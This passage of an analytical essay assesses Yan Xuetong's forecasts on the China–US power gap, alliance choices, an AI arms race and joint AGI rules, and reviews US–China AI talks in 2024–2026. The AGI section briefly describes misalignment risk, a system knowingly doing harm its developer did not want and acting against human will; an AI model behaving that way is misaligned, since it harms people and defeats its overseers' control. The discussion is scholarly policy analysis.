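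He partly recognises the problem. In the same review he wrote that predictions which match mainstream opinion contribute little even when they come true, and he advised forecasters to concentrate on less likely events. But his score counts every prediction equally. His best piece of evidence is his forecast of a two-superpower world, which went against the opinion of most respondents to the 2011 newspaper poll, though whether it came true depends on what counts as a superpower.

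The 296 predictions are also not independent, because one wrong assumption about Chinese growth can make many of them wrong at once. If they were independent, the score would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the true margin is wider. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether 82.3% is close enough to the 85% at which Yan thinks forecasts become good enough to act on. Other scholars gave their own assessments at the seminar, but Yan wrote the published review. A fairer test would have outsiders judge each prediction against criteria set in advance.

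### From a wider gap to a narrower one

At the same seminar Yan said that over the next ten years the gap in strength between China and the United States "might not tend to narrow but rather widen". He gave no reasons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's strength gap with the US will widen as competition deepens*, but warned colleagues against "wishful thinking". In his written review he said only that nobody could rule out a wider gap. China's output had fallen from 77.3% of America's in 2021 to 64.5% in the first half of 2023, mainly because growth had stalled and the yuan had weakened.

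Later in 2024 he was slightly more hopeful. He saw no "big prospect" of China closing the gap by 2034 but thought it could stop the gap from widening, according to a digest of his statements that csloh reprinted. He was more pessimistic about military strength over the next five years because the United States spent more than $900 billion a year on defence, China spent less than 30% of that, and American forces were gaining combat experience.

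In December 2025 Yan published *Inflection of History* (历史的拐点), a forecast of the international order from 2025 to 2035, in which he expects the gap to narrow significantly. The South China Morning Post's *How narrowing China-US gap could reshape global power play by 2035* (2026) quotes him at the book's launch as saying that by 2035 "we will be competing on equal footing with the US". He still did not expect China to overtake the United States, saying that ten years would be too short to close the gaps in military strength, basic science and higher education, though China might do better in particular technologies. He also forecasts in the book both an arms race in AI-enabled weapons and joint rules for AI.

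The main reason for the change is Donald Trump's return to office. In his summary of the book, which Jia (2026) introduces in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan argues that American allies treated Trump's first term as an exception and expected the United States to become reliable again. After his re-election, they realized that such presidents could keep coming back. Yan thinks that by 2035 allies may no longer trust any American policy to last more than four years, whoever is in office, and that American strategic credibility may be lower than China's.

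He also gives an economic reason, which is that other major powers may come to trade more with China if it keeps supporting open trade while the United States restricts it. He expects American governments to imitate Chinese policies as China catches up, and thinks Joe Biden's government did so when it subsidised the semiconductor industry. The more alike the two countries' domestic policies become, the smaller the United States' advantage over China in political appeal will be.

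Yan's formula for comprehensive national power, which multiplies political might by the sum of military, economic and cultural strength, shows how lost credibility could narrow the gap by itself. Suppose that this sum is 30 for the United States and 20 for China, and that both have a political might of 1. China then has 67% of America's power. If American political might falls to 0.8, the American total drops to 24 and China has 83%, although neither country's economy or army has changed. But Yan also expects the gap in military equipment to narrow, which lost credibility cannot explain. In the summary he does not say how China will catch up while spending so much less, an objection he raised himself in 2024.

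So far, events have moved in the direction Yan now predicts. The Nightly's *Asia Power Index* reported that the American lead in Lowy's 2024 index was the largest since the series began in 2018, which fitted Yan's pessimism that January. The lead then shrank by more than two points in 2025, according to Patton's *Turbulence and uncertainty* (2025), and by 2026 it was 5.3 points, the smallest on record. Lowy attributes the latest change "more to Washington's missteps than Beijing's advances". The Lowy Institute's *United States* (2026) blames tariffs and Trump's treatment of allies for a record fall in American diplomatic influence, and the war with Iran for using up missile stocks and drawing forces away from the Pacific.

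This supports Yan's explanation better than his ten-year forecast. A later government could replace the missiles within a few years, and might win back some of the influence. Yan's forecasts of the gap have also tended to follow the latest trend. After a decade of fast growth, he expected China to draw level. After two weak years he expected the gap to widen, and after Trump's first year back in office he expected it to narrow. He was right to revise his forecast when conditions changed, but a forecast that reversed in less than two years is weak evidence about 2035. His forecast that both countries would stay far ahead of other countries did not change in that time.

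Opinion surveys offer some support for the claim about credibility. Three years ago, people around the world viewed the United States more favourably than China, but they no longer do, according to GZERO Media's *Will China ever replace the US as the world's dominant superpower?* (2026). In a 2026 survey of South-East Asians, a narrow majority would choose China if their region had to side with one power. But Fulcrum's *A harder balance to keep in Southeast Asia* notes that more respondents worry about China's growing influence than welcome it. Asked what could worsen their view of China, 30.3% named interference in their countries' domestic affairs and 28% named its strong-arm tactics in the South China Sea and on the Mekong.

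Those answers expose a weakness in Yan's argument that continuity in foreign policy builds trust. A neighbour that is quite sure China will keep pressing its territorial claims may trust it less for that reason. Yan also takes China's continuity for granted. He discusses whether Trump will leave office on schedule, but in the summary he does not consider who will lead China in 2035 or how they will come to power. Semafor's *How China can muddle through to superpower status* lists the lack of a clear succession plan among the problems that policymakers see in China's future, although it presents a scenario in which China is an unrivalled power by 2036.

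Yan was more pessimistic about the next few years than about 2035. He thought Trump's "mafia-style extortion tactics" could turn economic competition into military conflict, and that fewer than 20 official channels for dialogue might remain at the end of Trump's second term, down from more than 100 at the start of his first. In January 2026 he doubted that a visit by Trump to Beijing would improve relations, recalling that Trump had started a trade war soon after his 2017 visit. By September relations were thawing, according to *The U.S. should be 'more confident' and less worried about losing ground* (Ang, 2026), and Xi Jinping visited the White House that month. This may not count against Yan's forecast, since the earlier trade war also began only after the 2017 visit.

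### Technical standards and the choice of sides

Yan expects that by 2035 most countries will choose between the two powers issue by issue. Among the larger ones, he thinks Brazil and Russia will side with China, while France and Germany will hedge from a fairly neutral position. He expects India, Japan and Britain to lean towards the United States but become less willing to help contain China. He thinks the United States will still have more military partners but will cooperate with them less closely.

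Technical standards help explain two of these forecasts. Yan thinks the United States will be Brazil's greatest cybersecurity threat, and that Brazil will need Chinese technology to protect its networks and develop its digital economy. Brazil will therefore probably adopt Chinese standards, and its economic and technological cooperation with China may far exceed its cooperation with the United States. Japan depends on American military protection, so he expects it to choose American standards. Because shared standards make digital trade easier, Japan may then do more digital business with the United States than with China.

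In both cases a government's choice of standards follows from its fears about security, and the standards then make that choice harder to reverse. Yan gave technology a larger role than this in 2020. Japan's reliance on American forces, which dates from the Cold War, still determines whose digital technology it will use.

Russia's choice owes more to a lack of alternatives. Yan expects it to need foreign help with its underdeveloped digital economy, but thinks the war in Ukraine will still prevent serious technological cooperation with the United States, Germany or Japan. Russia will worry about depending on Chinese technology but may have no better option.

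Yan expected East Asian countries to keep hedging in the decade to 2023, but later admitted that many had chosen sides. His new forecast for Japan relies on a similar idea, that a stronger China will draw its neighbours towards a position between the two superpowers, although he now also cites their distrust of Washington. Ng (2026) offers some early support in *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia*, writing that the shift in power could leave the region more uncertain as countries hedge against both superpowers. This hedging is more defensive than the kind Yan describes, because these countries want protection from China as well as from American unreliability.

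The forecast for Brazil is the boldest, because Yan expects the country to stop hedging and side firmly with China. Brazil's elected presidents differ sharply on foreign policy. Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022) aligned himself with Trump, while his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has sought closer ties with China. If allies cannot rely on American policy for more than four years because elections may reverse it, China should be careful about relying on Brazil's policy for the same reason.

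## The AI arms race and rules for AGI in Yan's forecast for 2035

Yan expects the United States and China to compete hard over AI-enabled weapons in the next decade, and also to write rules for AI together. He derives both predictions from the narrowing power gap between the two countries. The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of the January 2026 summary of his book, which Jia introduced and whose English translation Yan reviewed. In those paragraphs he names no weapon, company or AI model.

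### Why parity would bring an arms race and caution

Yan reasons that the closer two rivals are in military strength, the more each wants an advantage. When they are nearly level, a modest improvement could put either in front, while a country that is far ahead can tolerate small gains by its competitor. Yan calls intelligentisation, the Chinese military term for building AI into weapons, command and planning, a basic trend of the digital age. He therefore expects much of the arms race to be about AI.

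He also expects the two militaries to reorganise. Software that finds a target in seconds is of little use if the order to fire has to pass through several headquarters. China has already begun this kind of reform. In April 2024 it dissolved the branch of its armed forces responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare and divided the work among new forces.

China's military plans fit this part of the forecast. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a book from China's National Defense University, treats intelligentised warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping wants the armed forces to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. Yan's target year is also an official Chinese deadline, so a Chinese build-up by then is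 one of his safer predictions.

Yan then argues that parity strengthens deterrence. As the gap in the size and quality of the two countries' military equipment narrows, each side has more to fear from a war, and a more intense arms race increases that fear. He expects their military dialogue to focus mainly on preventing war and escalation. He also thinks rivals of similar strength tend to copy each other's strategies, which makes each easier for the other to understand. His example is the trade war, in which China answered American tariffs proportionately in 2018 and, in his account, surprised Trump with firm reciprocal measures in 2025. He expects both governments to treat responses in kind as normal by 2035.

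Yan compares this with the Cold War, arguing that war was more likely in its early years than after the United States and the Soviet Union had reached a rough balance. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when America had far more nuclear weapons, supports his argument. But one of the best-known nuclear false alarms came in September 1983, long after the balance had formed. A Soviet satellite system signalled incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged within minutes that the warning was false. Under deterrence, neither government had a reason to attack that night, but the faulty system and the short time available to check it still created danger.

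### Whether AI weakens deterrence

Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, thinks military AI will make this kind of danger worse. It can leave commanders less time to decide and give them advice whose basis they cannot inspect. False data or a cyberattack could corrupt that advice. If both sides use such systems, a local incident could escalate before senior officials understand it.

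Yan's argument is about whether governments want a war, while Qi is mostly worried about wars that neither government wants. Both could be right, and the risk would then depend on which effect is larger. If the two militaries had ten dangerous encounters a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to war, the chance of war over ten years would be about 9.5%. If caution halved the number of encounters but faster weapons tripled the danger of each, the chance would rise to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the risk of war can rise even when governments are more cautious.

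Yan expects military dialogue to remain limited to senior officials, without regular exchanges at lower levels, which would make the problem harder. Senior contacts help most in a crisis that lasts for days, such as the Cuban missile crisis. If two drones collide and their control systems respond within seconds, nearby officers, who in Yan's forecast will hardly know their counterparts, will make the first decisions.

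Qi also challenges the nuclear part of the argument. A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive a first strike. Better reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. Fearing this, the weaker side might feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise warns that American military AI could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes. The paper blames Washington, although Chinese systems could have the same effect.

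Yan could reply that this danger comes from inequality between the two countries and should shrink as China catches up. That is a fair answer for 2035, but it is weak for the years before then because China's nuclear arsenal is still several times smaller than America's. If he is right about parity, the most dangerous period may be the years just before China reaches it.

It is also unclear how the two governments would know they had reached parity. Satellites can photograph missile silos and shipyards but cannot show how well a targeting program works. Bresnick (2024) wrote in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that it was difficult to establish where either military stood in developing and adopting AI. A government may take risks that parity should have discouraged if it underestimates its rival's software, and will spend more if it overestimates it.

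### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, rejects the term "AI arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces, and that spending on military AI was too small a part of defence budgets to qualify. He also compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Armies will adopt it for logistics, maintenance and intelligence as well as for weapons, so countries cannot stockpile it like warheads.

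Yan uses "arms race" more loosely than Scharre, for rivals who each try to increase their military advantage. By that standard the race has begun. Qi writes that China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but that neither country is willing to look weak and each treats the other's deployments as a reason to invest more. To meet Scharre's standard, Yan's forecast would need evidence of faster growth, but China's official defence budget has recently grown at a steady rate of roughly 7% a year.

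The choice of term matters because Scharre's main worry is safety. He thinks competition could lead militaries to deploy AI systems before testing them properly. Such a race could be dangerous even if it cost very little. Yan expects an intense race to make governments more cautious about going to war, but it could also make them less careful about whether their weapons are reliable.

### What Yan says about AGI

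Yan writes that AI is moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities across most kinds of intellectual work. He thinks it could act against human will and cause a catastrophe for humankind. He lists four dangers, which he attributes to unnamed "researchers": misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

The list very probably comes from Google DeepMind, directly or through another writer. Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company used the same four categories, in the same order, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They define them roughly as follows:

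- Misuse: a person tells an AI system to do harm that its developer did not intend, such as helping with a cyberattack.
- Misalignment: the system itself knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not want.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it, for example because it lacks information about the situation.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented it.

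An arms race is mainly a structural risk. Each government may act sensibly given what it expects the other to do, yet both may end up deploying systems that neither trusts. Yan does not connect the arms race to this risk, although doing so would link the two halves of his forecast. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, for which they propose technical remedies, and largely leave aside structural risks, where a theorist of great-power politics could add most.

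Yan writes that the consequences could be no less severe than nuclear winter, the long period of cold and failed harvests that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. He does not explain how AGI would do comparable damage. But he expects fear of AGI to push the United States and China into agreements, as fear of nuclear war did with the Cold War superpowers.

### From a bilateral deal to wider rules

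Yan forecasts that by 2035 the United States and China may agree on norms for both the "innovation and application" of AI and AGI. He also expects some bilateral norms for cyberspace, to stop cyberattacks from escalating into military conflict. Because their digital capabilities may far exceed everyone else's, he thinks the two powers will negotiate with each other first and then offer the result to the world as a model. He compares this to how Washington and Moscow promoted nuclear non-proliferation.

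That process produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States presented a draft to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own draft to the UN General Assembly in September. They disagreed mainly about NATO. The United States had proposed a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several allied countries, and the Soviet Union feared that the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The United States let the plan lapse, and by the end of 1966 the negotiators had largely settled on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons to anyone.

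In August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts, leaving the inspections clause blank because they had not agreed on it. They completed the article in January 1968 and presented a joint draft in March. Countries without nuclear weapons won concessions during the talks, including access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for signature on 1 July.

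The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports Yan's view that two hostile powers can write rules together and persuade most other countries to accept them. But China condemned the treaty as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992, and India never joined. India or the European Union could make the same complaint about rules for AGI written by Washington and Beijing alone.

The comparison is weaker on whom the rules would restrain. The treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb, while the superpowers kept theirs. Rules for AGI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves, because their companies are the most likely to build it. A closer precedent is the two 1972 agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles and missile defences. Those agreements took longer to reach and depended on each side's ability to count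 the other's launchers by satellite.

AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons. The superpowers could promise not to hand over warheads because they owned all of them, but private companies develop the leading AI models. An American president who signed a deal would probably need a law to make those companies comply. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can copy and run them. A government cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so Beijing would have to restrict the publishing of weights, which has helped Chinese companies win users abroad.

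Verification may be the largest difficulty. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving videos. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could count the chips and monitor the largest data centres. This would become less effective as developers learned to train capable models with fewer chips.

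The date is also a problem because some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within a few years. If AGI arrived in 2029 and the rules in 2035, the two countries would have had the technology for six years before agreeing how to control it. The non-proliferation treaty was signed almost three years after the first American draft and 23 years after the first nuclear test. Yan writes "by 2035", which allows for an earlier deal, but he gives no separate date for AGI and does not discuss what would happen if it came before the rules.

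### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on technology. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Qi calls this an important political foundation, but also argues that the problem extends beyond who makes the final decision, because AI can be used at many points in the systems that inform it.

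The talks resumed under Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua. Officials held the dialogue planned for September in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

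Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements were nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and announced that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text still used "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

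Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the non-proliferation treaty, so the new channel could be an early step on the route Yan describes. It could also go unused. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

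Qi proposes that such a channel be used only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local or spreading, leaving blame for later. Each side would quickly send a few facts, such as the time, the sector affected, signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem. Bessent told an American audience in November that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). But a week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

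The governments had set the next round of talks for November. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as due. He wanted the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring the talks closer to the rules on development that Yan forecasts. So far the public commitments cover only discussion and warnings, and trade officials have led the talks. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits the weapons central to the arms race Yan forecasts.

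The two countries did start with bilateral talks, as Yan expected. But he thought they might build a mechanism for managing competition after Trump's second term, when China was closer to parity, and they began within months, under Trump himself. Fear of a capable technology may be enough to start talks without general parity. There are also more self-interested reasons to attend. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that, according to former American officials, the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

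Yan's doubts about American credibility also apply to these agreements. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A deal that rests on their friendship may not outlast Trump's term. A ratified treaty would be harder to abandon than a channel the two presidents agreed on at a summit, though American presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

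Beijing has also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). It could use these partnerships to spread a later agreement with the United States, or to write its own rules with these countries. Yan's route allows for the first use, since it puts the US–China agreement first.

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, instead describes the relationship as "symbiotic competition". The term implies that the rivals also need each other, so neither gains by crippling the other. Yan's forecast requires much less goodwill, since two governments can agree on rules because they fear the same catastrophe. Recent American policy fits his forecast better. Washington imposed new curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), even as it prepared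 to discuss AI risks with Beijing. Each new restriction gives China another reason to develop its own chips and reduces the mutual dependence that symbiosis would require.
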